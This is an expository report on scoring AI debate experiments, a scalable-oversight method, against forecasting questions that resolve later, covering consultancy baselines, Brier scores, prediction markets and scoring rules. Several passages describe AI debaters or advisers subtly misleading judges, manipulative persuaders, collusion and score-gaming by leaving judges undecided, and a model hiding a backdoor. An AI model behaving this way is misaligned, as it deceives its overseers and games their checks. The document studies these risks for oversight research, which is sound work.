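# Scoring AI debates on forecasting questions that resolve later

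## Background: AI debate and forecasting questions

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. The protocol is meant for questions the judge could not settle alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts it among the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to evaluate directly.

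That purpose makes debate awkward to test, because an experimenter needs the right answer to check whether the judge chose correctly. Forecasting questions are one source of right answers. A forecasting question is a question about a future event, with written rules for deciding the answer by a set date. The experimenter can hold the debate before anyone knows the answer, record the judge's verdict, and score it later by looking up what happened.

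### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the debate protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor grade. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognize a good result in others that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In a third kind of task, people can't judge the result either, because the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle for them to spot. In debate, a second, equally capable system points out the flaw, the first system replies, and the two continue until the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle.

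In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until one of them has nothing left to add, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place, so a debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

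AI debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth persuasively, since an able opponent will expose anything false. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Their support for it is partly mathematical, and they illustrate it with the example of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some huge number. The judge can check whether one number is prime but could never count them all. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks the false part, and they are soon arguing over a single number, which the judge checks.

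In general, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. If the same judge inspects a single answer with no opponent, it can decide only problems in NP, those whose solutions come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Real judges are not algorithms, and no trained system plays perfectly.

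In the original proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for and may even agree. Experiments usually assign the sides instead, so one debater always defends a wrong answer and the experimenter can see whether it wins. Irving and colleagues assigned sides in their own small test, which used images of handwritten digits and search programs in place of language models. Both players saw the image, while the judge saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. The judge classified 59.4% of images correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels revealed in a debate where the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could change its answer during the debate, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time, which is a good practical reason to make debaters commit to an answer before they begin.

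Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the idea into a protocol for arguments in ordinary language. Their debaters were mostly human, many from New York University's debate team, and they argued over reading-comprehension questions about short stories that the judge had not read. A session ran like this:

- The judge read the question and the two possible answers, and stated a probability for each.
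- The debaters, randomly assigned to the two answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
- In each later round the judge commented or put questions, then the debaters replied in turn. Each turn had a limit of 750 characters, up to 250 of which could be verified quotations from the story.
- After each round the judge gave an updated probability and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The last probability stood as the verdict.

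The judge states a probability before any argument and another at the end. This feature matters most for forecasting because the difference between the two shows how the debate changed the judge's estimate.

Machine-learning papers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates these methods from AI debate, and so does this report, which uses "AI debate" only when a judge decides between the sides.

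### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done equally well after listening to one adviser. To test this, experimenters run a second condition called consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate.

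They were worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training favours whatever they rate highly, so if the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Consultancy is a worst-case version of that arrangement, in which a persuasive expert advises a person who can't check the claims, and the expert is equally likely to be arguing for something true or false. Because the chance is even, the consultant's side gives no information about which answer is correct, and a judge can't score well just by agreeing.

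Judges in these human experiments reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can point out. But when GPT-4 argued in place of the humans, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues also got mixed results with much more recent models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after Claude Opus 4.5 argued the case. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. When AI models judged the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop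 was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The consultancy baseline may be too easy to beat, because an adviser forced to defend an answer it would never have given is a poor stand-in for a real AI assistant. Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy, where the adviser works out its own answer and then argues for it. Against this tougher baseline, debate with a critic free to agree or disagree still helped on three of the five pairs of models they tried, all on coding and logic puzzles, and made no difference on the other two. A weak baseline therefore doesn't fully explain debate's advantage, but readers should check which kind of consultancy debate beat in any given result.

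### The parts of a forecasting question

One example of a forecasting question is "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" from Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast future events. The question resolved No because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline.

The wording leaves a good deal open, because the US government publishes several unemployment rates, some seasonally adjusted and some not, and later revises some of its figures. The resolution criteria, which are the written rules for how and when the question resolves, deal with this. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that authors define every term, name an authoritative source that will still exist when the question resolves, cover borderline cases, and provide a fallback in case the source stops publishing. The guidelines also recommend a test from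 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 passes.

A question also has three dates. Forecasting begins on the open date, after which Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the question's text. After the close date, nobody can enter or update a forecast. By the resolution date, it should be clear whether the event happened, although the question's author often has to guess this date. If the outcome will be known at a scheduled time, as with a data release, the question should close just before then. If the time is unknown, as with a rocket launch, the question can be closed retroactively to a time before the launch, so that people who forecast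 after watching it don't gain an advantage.

To resolve a question is to settle it officially, which only administrators can do at Metaculus. A yes-or-no question normally resolves Yes or No, but administrators can also declare it Ambiguous, if it remains unclear what happened, or Annulled, if events have overturned an assumption behind the question. Ambiguous and Annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

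### What the platforms supply

Existing platforms supply the question, the crowd's current numerical forecast, and an official outcome, so an experimenter doesn't have to write such questions from scratch.

On Metaculus, the crowd forecast is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Users state probabilities directly and stake no money on them. Many questions belong to tournaments, which group them by theme and pay prizes for accuracy.

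Prediction markets get their probabilities from trading. A contract on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of about 25%. Prices on Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, have the same meaning. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those offers are 34 and 40 cents, it shows 37%.

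Kalshi and Polymarket differ in who decides what happened. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract names its rules and its source, and the company applies them once the data arrive, usually within hours. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, it stands. A dispute triggers a second proposal, and a second dispute triggers a vote among holders of the digital token UMA, so a contested question takes four to six days to settle.

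Researchers already use these platforms to measure how well AI systems forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that issues 1,000 new questions every two weeks. About half its sources are forecasting platforms and markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket. The rest are public datasets from which a program generates questions by template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. These questions are plentiful and easy to resolve, but no crowd has forecast them.

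### The Brier score

Karger and colleagues score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Experimenters average the Brier score over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, since (0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

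The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks an event is 70% likely. Saying 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better, and is the same score the judge would get by saying 0.5. Other scoring rules are also strictly proper, including the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges.

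### The basic procedure

Put together, a test of AI debate on forecasting questions runs as follows.

1. Pick a yes-or-no question that is still open, and save its wording, resolution criteria, source and dates.
2. Show the judge the question with no arguments, and record the judge's probability of YES.
3. Assign one debater to YES and the other to NO, and hold the debate for a fixed number of rounds.
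4. Record the verdict, here the judge's probability of YES after reading the debate, and lock it along with the transcript.
5. Wait for the resolution date.
6. Take the official resolution as ground truth, the answer against which to score the verdict. Discard the question if it resolves as Ambiguous or Annulled.
7. Compute the Brier score of the probability from step 2 and of the verdict from step 4, and average each over all the questions.

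The judge lift is the improvement from the first average to the second. If a judge moves from 0.40 to 0.65 on a question that resolves YES, their score improves from 0.36 to 0.1225, a lift of about 0.24. If the question resolves NO, the same move worsens their score from 0.16 to 0.4225. To test debate against consultancy, the experimenter repeats the procedure on the same questions with new judges, replacing the two debaters at step 3 with a single consultant, and compares the two lifts.

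## Why a later answer helps in testing debate

Waiting months for an event is a slow way to mark a test. Experimenters who want results this week can use questions whose answers they already have, and nearly all debate experiments do. The argument for waiting anyway has four steps:

1. People need debate for questions that the judge can't check.
2. Experimenters need an answer to score the verdict against, so they use questions whose answer they know and the judge doesn't.
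3. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question at the time of the debate, yet it later gets an answer that no experimenter chose.
4. A forecasting question therefore tests debate under real ignorance, where the usual questions test it under ignorance that the experimenter arranged.

Step 1 only restates the purpose that Irving and colleagues gave the protocol, and step 2 describes the field fairly. A critic should challenge step 3, because its "nobody" includes the debaters.

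### The answers experimenters use now

Experimenters need to know the true answer whichever measure they use. Most report the judge's accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) instead proposes the agent score difference, which is the score a debater earns when arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns when arguing for the false one. The rationale is that a good protocol should give truth an advantage over falsehood, which accuracy measures only indirectly. Calculating the difference still requires knowing which answer was true.

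Human judges also need the answers. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described judges who answer many questions and learn whether they were right, so that the experiment also trains them to judge. On open forecasting questions, judges would wait months for this feedback.

The most common source of answers is a text that the judge hasn't seen, such as the short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that Michael and colleagues used. Julian Michael explained in another talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this is because repeatable test settings are hard to find and reading comprehension is a workable proxy. This arrangement takes few resources, and the answers are about as certain as answers can be. Its weakness is that the judge lacks only the text, which they could read in half an hour. Carro and colleagues make the related point that a system far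 more capable than people would probably outdo them in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge of facts. Withholding a story from the judge reproduces only a small part of that gap.

A computer can check answers to maths and coding questions, for example by running a program's tests. Elasky and colleagues used coding and logic puzzles of this kind. The judge is too weak to solve the problem, so nothing has to be hidden from it. But such questions often depend on a single error, and once a debater has pointed to the faulty line, there may be little left to argue about. Disputes over policy or strategy rarely end that way, because the evidence is incomplete and conflicting, and the judge has to decide how much each piece counts.

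Factual claims that experts have settled are closer to those disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already labelled the claims by checking them against journal articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, then questioned two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Afterwards, the judge answered again.

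The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. The headline figure of a 15.2% improvement for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Compared with where they started, these judges gained only 6.9 points from debate. For sceptical judges, the gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Consultancy did the most harm when a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started with the right answer. Only 49.3% of those judges kept that answer.

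Rahman and colleagues also computed Brier scores from the judges' stated confidence, and got 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always says 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate. They did clearly worse after consultancy, mainly because they were overconfident. A forecasting test scores probabilities directly, so it would penalize the same overconfidence.

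Expert labels have limits as ground truth. If a debate led a judge to a truth that the experts had missed, the experimenter would mark the judge wrong. Questions that experts have settled also have published answers, which a model may have read. Rahman and colleagues also excluded claims whose truth depends heavily on the date, which removes nearly every question a forecaster would ask. They repeated the comparison on claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges.

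In Carro and colleagues' study, the models had probably already read the answers. The researchers wrote 100 questions, ten on each of ten developments such as supersonic aircraft, exascale computing and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each question they took a true statement from a reliable source, such as NASA, and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. No expert in the relevant fields checked the statements. The study used 507 human judges across five conditions. The human judges' gain of about 16 points comes from only one condition, in which a single judge read a debate and answered the question debated.

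Most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. Models in which the experimenters had planted no beliefs averaged about 80% before reading any debate. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.8% to 91.3%, GPT-4o from 86.4% to 84.9%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate added little because the facts were already in the models' training data. That doesn't fully explain the results, since Gemma-3-4B had plenty of room to improve and got much worse. The researchers suggest that the small models are also poor at evaluating a stronger model's arguments.

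One of Carro and colleagues' questions is about quantum computers in 2030. The true statement is that the consulting firm McKinsey expects 2,000 to 5,000 of them to be operational by then, and the false statement is that McKinsey expects the first one by then. Carro and colleagues could therefore score whether a judge picked out McKinsey's real estimate, but they had no way to score a judge on whether that estimate was good.

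### What changes when the answer comes later

Carro and colleagues wanted to test debate on topics where people already hold beliefs, because a judge's beliefs are part of what debate has to overcome. But they note that the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as polarized political ones, often have no objective answer to score against. Forecasting questions ease this problem. People disagree bitterly about what a new tariff will do, but a question about the official inflation rate next June will still resolve.

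Experimenters also don't have to invent falsehoods when the answer comes later. If they write the wrong answer themselves, its style can reveal that it is false. Rahman and colleagues screened their claims for such stylistic cues, and Carro and colleagues matched their pairs of statements for length. With a yes-or-no forecasting question, both debaters defend an answer to the same question, and neither answer has been shown to be false at the time of the debate.

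The debaters' task may also be more natural when the answer isn't known yet. Developers train models to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues worried that a model defending a statement it knew to be false would drift towards its opponent's position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning throughout. On an open question, neither debater has to contradict a known fact, but if one answer seems much more likely, one of them still has to argue for something it considers unlikely.

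It also helps that the experimenter doesn't know the answers. Someone who knows them can adjust the prompts, the number of rounds or the judge's instructions until the honest side wins, perhaps without noticing how closely the adjustments fit those particular questions. Nobody can do this with answers that don't exist yet. But experimenters still choose the questions, and one who picks mostly unlikely events has a good idea of how most of the questions will resolve.

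### Three reasons a judge may not know

A judge may not know the answer because someone is hiding it, because checking it would take too many resources, or because it doesn't exist yet. The reason in debate experiments differs from the reason in debate's intended uses.

| Why the judge doesn't know | Example | Can a debater know the answer? | When can an experimenter score the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
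| Someone is hiding the answer | What happens in a story that only the debaters have read | Yes | At once |
| Checking costs too much | How many primes lie below a huge number, or whether a large program contains a backdoor | Possibly | Only after someone pays for the check |
| The answer doesn't exist yet | Whether unemployment will stay above 5% until a set date | No | At resolution |

The questions that motivated debate mostly take too much work to check, so experimenters rarely use them, since scoring even one verdict would require doing that work. Hidden stories and forecasting questions are both substitutes. When a story is hidden from the judge, the debaters know the right answer, as debate assumes they do, but the judge's ignorance is artificial. With a forecasting question, the judge and the experimenter really don't know the answer, but the debaters don't know it either.

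### The objection that nobody can know the answer

In the prime-counting game, a wrong total forces Alice to make a smaller false claim that Bob can find. Forecasts don't have this structure. If one debater argues that unemployment will stay above 5% and the other argues that it won't, both may be honest, and there may be no false step for either to find. A critic can fairly say that this tests debate on a different task from the one it was designed for.

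To argue about the future, debaters still have to make claims about the present and the past, such as that the rate has fallen three months in a row, that it has never fallen this fast outside a recovery, or that the government is about to revise the series. These claims are already true or false, and an opponent can expose a false one just as in any other debate. Forecasting adds a step from those facts to a probability. Two debaters can agree on every fact about the labour market and still disagree about whether those facts support a probability of 40% or 70%.

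On forecasting questions, a debate should move the judge towards the probability that the evidence supports, and some estimates of that probability can be better than others. A debater might have a better estimate than the judge, although whether today's models do is a separate empirical question. The resolution reveals only one outcome, not the best estimate, and that outcome will sometimes go against a judge who weighed the evidence perfectly. An experimenter therefore learns very little from any single debate and has to average over many.

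Some of the questions people want to use debate for also depend on future events. The choice between Alaska and Bali depends on whether the passport will arrive in time, which nobody can know during the debate. Whether a new AI system is safe to release is partly a forecast too. For decisions like these, a test that requires debaters to argue under uncertainty is closer to the real task than a quiz about a story.

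The objection holds for other uses of debate. Suppose a model has put a backdoor in a program and denies it. The model knows the answer, and the overseer wants the debate to reveal it. Success on forecasting questions would be good evidence that debate helps people weigh arguments, but only weak evidence that it catches a model hiding something it knows.

### Finnveden's forecasting "lab"

The closest published proposal appears to be in Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought. Finnveden wants AI systems that help people reach accurate beliefs on questions where feedback is poor, and he divides forecasting by how far ahead the forecaster looks.

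For very short forecasts, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report, he expects enough data for models to learn by trial and error. AI systems would write the questions, forecast them, and resolve them the next day. For forecasts more than a year ahead, he expects no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on people to rate the models' answers, and those people would need to know which answers deserve a high rating. He proposes using forecasts one to twelve months ahead as a "lab" where researchers would test which kinds of argument, and which ways for people and AI systems to work together, tend to produce accurate forecasts. They would then apply what they learned to the long-range questions.

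People have to be able to understand the lessons. Finnveden's example of a useful finding is that arguments from analogy tend to work well, or tend to work badly. A 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for reasons nobody can explain would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether it would work on a different kind of question. Debate suits this requirement quite well because each transcript records which arguments the judge heard and how the judge's probability changed in response.

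He wants two kinds of lab study. In one, researchers try to get the most accurate forecasts they can. In the other, a red team (people whose job is to make the system fail) makes the AI as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers see whether the people it advises notice or end up with terrible forecasts. If their forecasts are terrible, he argues, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could mislead people about both medium-range and long-range questions. He compares this to control evaluations, which test whether safety measures still work when the AI is working against them.

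An adviser can't hide the outcome of a forecasting question, because it hasn't happened yet, but a red team can still hide its own best estimate from the judge. Finnveden leaves open what exactly the red team should aim for, and the choice isn't trivial, since the red team doesn't know the outcome either. A natural version would have the AI privately record its honest probability and then try to push the judge as far from it as possible. Experimenters could measure how far the judge moved on the day of the debate, and how much accuracy the judge lost once the question resolves. Adding an honest opponent would make this a test of debate, by showing whether the judge ends up closer to the honest estimate when someone answers the misleading adviser.

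The Forethought essay ends with six kinds of project:

- benchmarks for AI forecasting
- systems that write and resolve forecasting questions automatically
- methods for testing models on past events without letting them see what happened next
- forecasting teams inside AI companies
- research on scalable oversight and on getting models to reveal what they know
- experiments on which arguments and interactions lead people towards the truth and which mislead them

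In August 2024, Finnveden worried that models weren't quite good enough to make automatic question writing easy. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), at the forecasting company FutureSearch, have since used AI agents that search the web to generate 1,499 varied questions and to resolve them several months later. Earlier automated systems relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which would give debaters little to argue about. A system like FutureSearch's could give an experimenter a large supply of questions that people might disagree about.

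The experiments on what leads people towards the truth are the closest to a test of debate, and Finnveden gives a practical reason to start them early. Researchers can, with some trouble, keep recent events from an AI model and ask it to "forecast" them, but they can't easily do this with people, who remember what happened. To learn how human judges respond to arguments about the future, researchers have to ask them questions that are still open and wait for those questions to resolve.

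None of this is a protocol for scoring debates. Earlier in the year, *Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024) had listed ways to get good advice from AI. One was to make scalable oversight work, for example through debate, preferably on controversial topics as well as technical ones. A separate one was to hold back a set of questions and see which methods generalize to them, which Finnveden thought especially feasible for forecasting. The Forethought essay comes closer to combining the two when it says developers might want to practise scalable oversight on tasks such as forecasting, but it doesn't describe two AI systems arguing YES and NO before a judge whose verdict is later checked against the outcome.

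### Davidson's method for finding manipulative arguments

For the experiments on arguments, Finnveden points to a method from Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*. It works in stages:

1. Train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements, some true and some false, where the researchers know which is which. The persuader may manipulate people if that works.
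2. Train an "analyser" AI to study these conversations and describe the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Train smaller "detector" AIs to recognize those techniques.
4. Use the detectors to warn people, including judges in AI debates, when a speaker is using one.

Davidson calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it works almost as well for falsehoods as for truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. The more debaters rely on asymmetric techniques, the more a debate favours the truth. Once a forecasting question resolves, researchers could compare how far a type of argument moved judges when it supported the side that turned out right and when it supported the other side. If appeals to expert opinion moved judges by ten points in both cases, they would be persuasive without helping judges work out which side was right.

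Davidson's plan does not use forecasts. An earlier draft, *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), is more specific about the statements. In the easy version, the persuader tries to convince crowd workers about a fixed set of human-verified claims from science or history. The harder version uses statements like those AI systems make in real use, such as an explanation of why code is written a certain way or an evaluation of a proposal for making AI safe. To establish which of these are true, researchers would pick some that an AI critic had disputed, investigate them in more depth than is normally practical, and keep the ones they became highly confident about.

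Forecasts would be hard to use in the training stage. A persuader learns by trying many statements and quickly finding out which ones worked, and the researchers repeat the cycle until it stops finding new techniques. If every statement took six months to resolve, the researchers could not sort honest persuasion from dishonest until long after the persuader had moved on to other techniques. It would be more workable to train the detectors on settled claims, then give them to judges in forecasting debates and test whether the warnings improve the judges' scores on questions that nobody could have answered in advance.

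## What debaters defend and how the verdict is scored

To measure whether warnings, or debate itself, improve a judge's forecasts, an experimenter first has to decide what the debaters argue for and what counts as a good verdict. Both decisions are easy when one answer is known to be right. They are harder for future events, because the evidence usually supports a probability rather than a definite YES or NO.

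### YES against NO

In the basic procedure, one debater argues for YES and the other for NO. These positions match the ways the question can resolve, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose probabilities for the debaters to defend. But if the evidence supports a 70% chance of YES, both debaters are defending an extreme, and the judge has to arrive at 70% without either of them arguing for it.

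Neither debater has a reason to help the judge settle on the probability that the evidence supports. Michael and colleagues scored each debater on the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's side. Under this rule, the NO debater's score rises as the judge's probability of YES falls from 70% to 30% to 5%, regardless of the evidence.

The rule has another weakness if developers use it to train two copies of the same model. When a judge ends at 90% for one side, the debaters score −0.15 and −3.32 (in base-2 logarithms), an average of −1.74. When the judge ends at 50%, each scores −1. Copies that win about equally often would therefore do better over many debates by leaving every judge undecided. The experimenter might not notice, because an undecided judge looks normal on a forecasting question, whereas on a question about a short story it is a sign that something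 went wrong. Scoring one debater by the judge's probability of YES and the other by the probability of NO removes the problem, since the two scores always add up to one.

Some questions also favour one side. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate mathematically, with each argument revealing one fact. If an answer is true only when several conditions all hold, the debater defending it may need a round for each condition, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning the ones that hold. Many forecasting questions depend on several conditions in this way. For example, a bill has to get through committee, the House and the Senate for Congress to pass it by December. The YES debater has to make a case for every stage, which gives NO the easier job in a short debate.

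The way the judge picks a winner also matters, because debaters adapt to it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) gives the example of a politician who hears two economists and announces that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. Although the rule is absurd, it helps the economist with more examples, who is more likely to have one that qualifies. A judge in a forecasting debate could similarly ask both sides for precedents from a particular decade. A debater with forty good precedents is more likely to have one from that decade than a debater with only two.

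### Two rival probabilities

Alternatively, the debaters can defend probabilities. One might argue that the chance is 30% and the other that it is 60%. The judge then decides which is closer to the truth or chooses their own number.

Kovařík and Carey's model allows questions such as "How likely is Y to be true?" Each debater names a probability, they take turns presenting evidence, and the judge ends with a probability. A debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the judge's probability minus the debater's own distance. If Alice defends 30%, Bob defends 60%, and the judge ends at 50%, Alice is 20 points away and Bob is 10, so Bob gains 10 points and Alice loses 10.

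A debater for YES would keep pushing the judge towards 100%, but Bob only wants to move the judge up to 60%. He gains nothing from moving the judge further, to 80%, because each point above 60% adds equally to the judge's distance from both debaters' numbers.

In the model, debaters who choose which probability to defend do best by naming the one that the judge will hold at the end, even if it's wrong. Both may name the same probability, which leaves them nothing to debate. An experimenter could avoid this by asking two different AI models for honest forecasts and holding a debate only when the forecasts are far apart.

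Swapping the speaking order can test a debate before the event resolves. Kovařík and Carey show that if the swap makes a large difference to the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. For example, a judge who ends at 40% when NO speaks last and 65% when YES speaks last is mostly following the last speaker.

Theorists have designed more elaborate protocols in which debaters argue about probabilities. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater proposes an answer, the other gives probabilities for it and for the smaller claims behind it, and the first then disputes the probability of one of those smaller claims. The protocol is for computational problems with definite answers, but forecasters could borrow its structure. Bob might give the bill a 90% chance in committee, 80% in the House if it passes committee, and 50% in the Senate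 if it passes the House, which makes 36% overall. Alice could challenge only the Senate figure, which would give the judge a much narrower question to decide.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses an older protocol in which a debater claims that a partly random computation will output 1 with a probability of at least two-thirds. The debater states a probability at each step, and the opponent can stop the debate at any step that looks wrong. The judge then settles the dispute by running that step many times and counting the results. The judge cannot do this for a forecasting question, because the event it asks about, such as a Senate vote, will happen only once.

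### Paying speakers for moving the judge

A third format, the discussion contest, assigns no positions. Speakers take turns addressing an audience that is betting on the question in a prediction market, and the organisers pay each speaker according to how much information the market price gained during their turn. The organisers can give two speakers equal time and see who added more, or auction each turn, which should go to whoever expects to add the most. Longer turns work better because listeners may need time to work out what an argument implies and trade on it. For AI debate, the judge's stated probability could replace the market price.

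On the day of the contest, the organisers can see that the price moved but not whether it moved the right way. If they pay for any movement, two speakers can collude. One talks the price up from 40 to 65 cents, the other talks it back down to 40, and both collect for a 25-cent move although the audience has learned nothing. Speakers can also earn as much with emotional appeals as with evidence. Traders may follow a speaker they don't believe because they expect other traders to follow. A judge who is scored on the outcome doesn't have that motive, but collusion would work just as well on a judge as on a market.

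Paying speakers only after the question resolves prevents the collusion. Suppose each speaker's payment is the improvement in the judge's Brier score during that speaker's turn. If the event happens, the speaker who moved the judge from 0.40 to 0.65 earns 0.2375, and the partner who moved the judge back to 0.40 loses 0.2375. If it doesn't happen, the first speaker loses 0.2625 and the partner earns it. Either way, the pair's payments sum to zero. The payments always add up to the total improvement in the judge's score, so speakers can't increase their combined payment by moving the judge back and forth.

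This scheme also rewards honesty in a way that assigned sides don't. In a single turn, speakers maximize their expected payment by leaving the judge at the probability they believe. If one speaker pushes the judge to 90% and the next believes 70%, the second can expect to earn money by bringing the judge back down to 70%. But speakers who agree have little reason to look for weak points in their shared view, which is the opponent's job in a debate. Payment also has to wait for the event, which makes the scheme awkward for training.

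### Honest advocacy for the less likely side

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and both debaters privately think a cut is 70% likely. Is the debater who has to argue NO lying?

A debater can argue for the less likely side without lying. There is a 30% chance that the bank won't cut, and there are real reasons why it might not. The debater can truthfully say that inflation has risen for two months and that the bank held rates the last time this happened. The judge knows that the experimenter assigned the sides, so "the answer is NO" states the debater's assigned position rather than its belief.

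Overstating the evidence is different. A debater makes a false claim if it says the bank never cuts while inflation is rising, when the bank has done so twice. It also makes a false claim if it says "I put the chance of a cut at 20%" when it puts the chance at 70%. Exaggerating the strength of real evidence is less obvious. For example, a debater misleads the judge if it calls a survey of ten economists decisive but wouldn't treat the survey as decisive in its own forecast. Experimenters could look for this by asking another copy of the same model, with no side to defend, how much the survey should change a forecast.

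The instructions in existing experiments don't make this distinction carefully. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery told debaters to argue for the assigned answer even if they thought it was false, and to look for an interpretation of the question that would make it right. They told consultants that their arguments didn't have to be correct. For grade-school maths problems, this produces the adversary that the experiment needs. In a forecasting debate, telling debaters to look for a favourable interpretation would encourage them to quibble about the resolution criteria, and telling them that their arguments didn't have to be correct would permit invented evidence. A better instruction would let debaters choose which evidence to stress, but require every factual claim to be true and every claim about the strength of evidence to be one they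 would accept from the other side.

Even debaters who follow that instruction can mislead through selection. Holland and colleagues point out that even when every claim is accurate and the verdict is correct, debaters still choose what to present, how to frame it and in what order. When the verdict is a probability, selection can also change the verdict, as an example based on Kovařík and Carey's model shows. The judge starts at even odds. YES has one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. NO has one that divides them by four, and three more that each halve them. If each side may present only one piece, each presents its strongest, the two cancel out, and the verdict is 50%. All the evidence together would give odds of one to eight, or about 11%, so the verdict is far off even though neither side said anything false. With four rounds, NO could have presented all its evidence.

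The model's judge takes each argument at face value and ignores that debaters pick their best ones. A better judge would ask NO whether it had more to say and notice if YES had run out of evidence.

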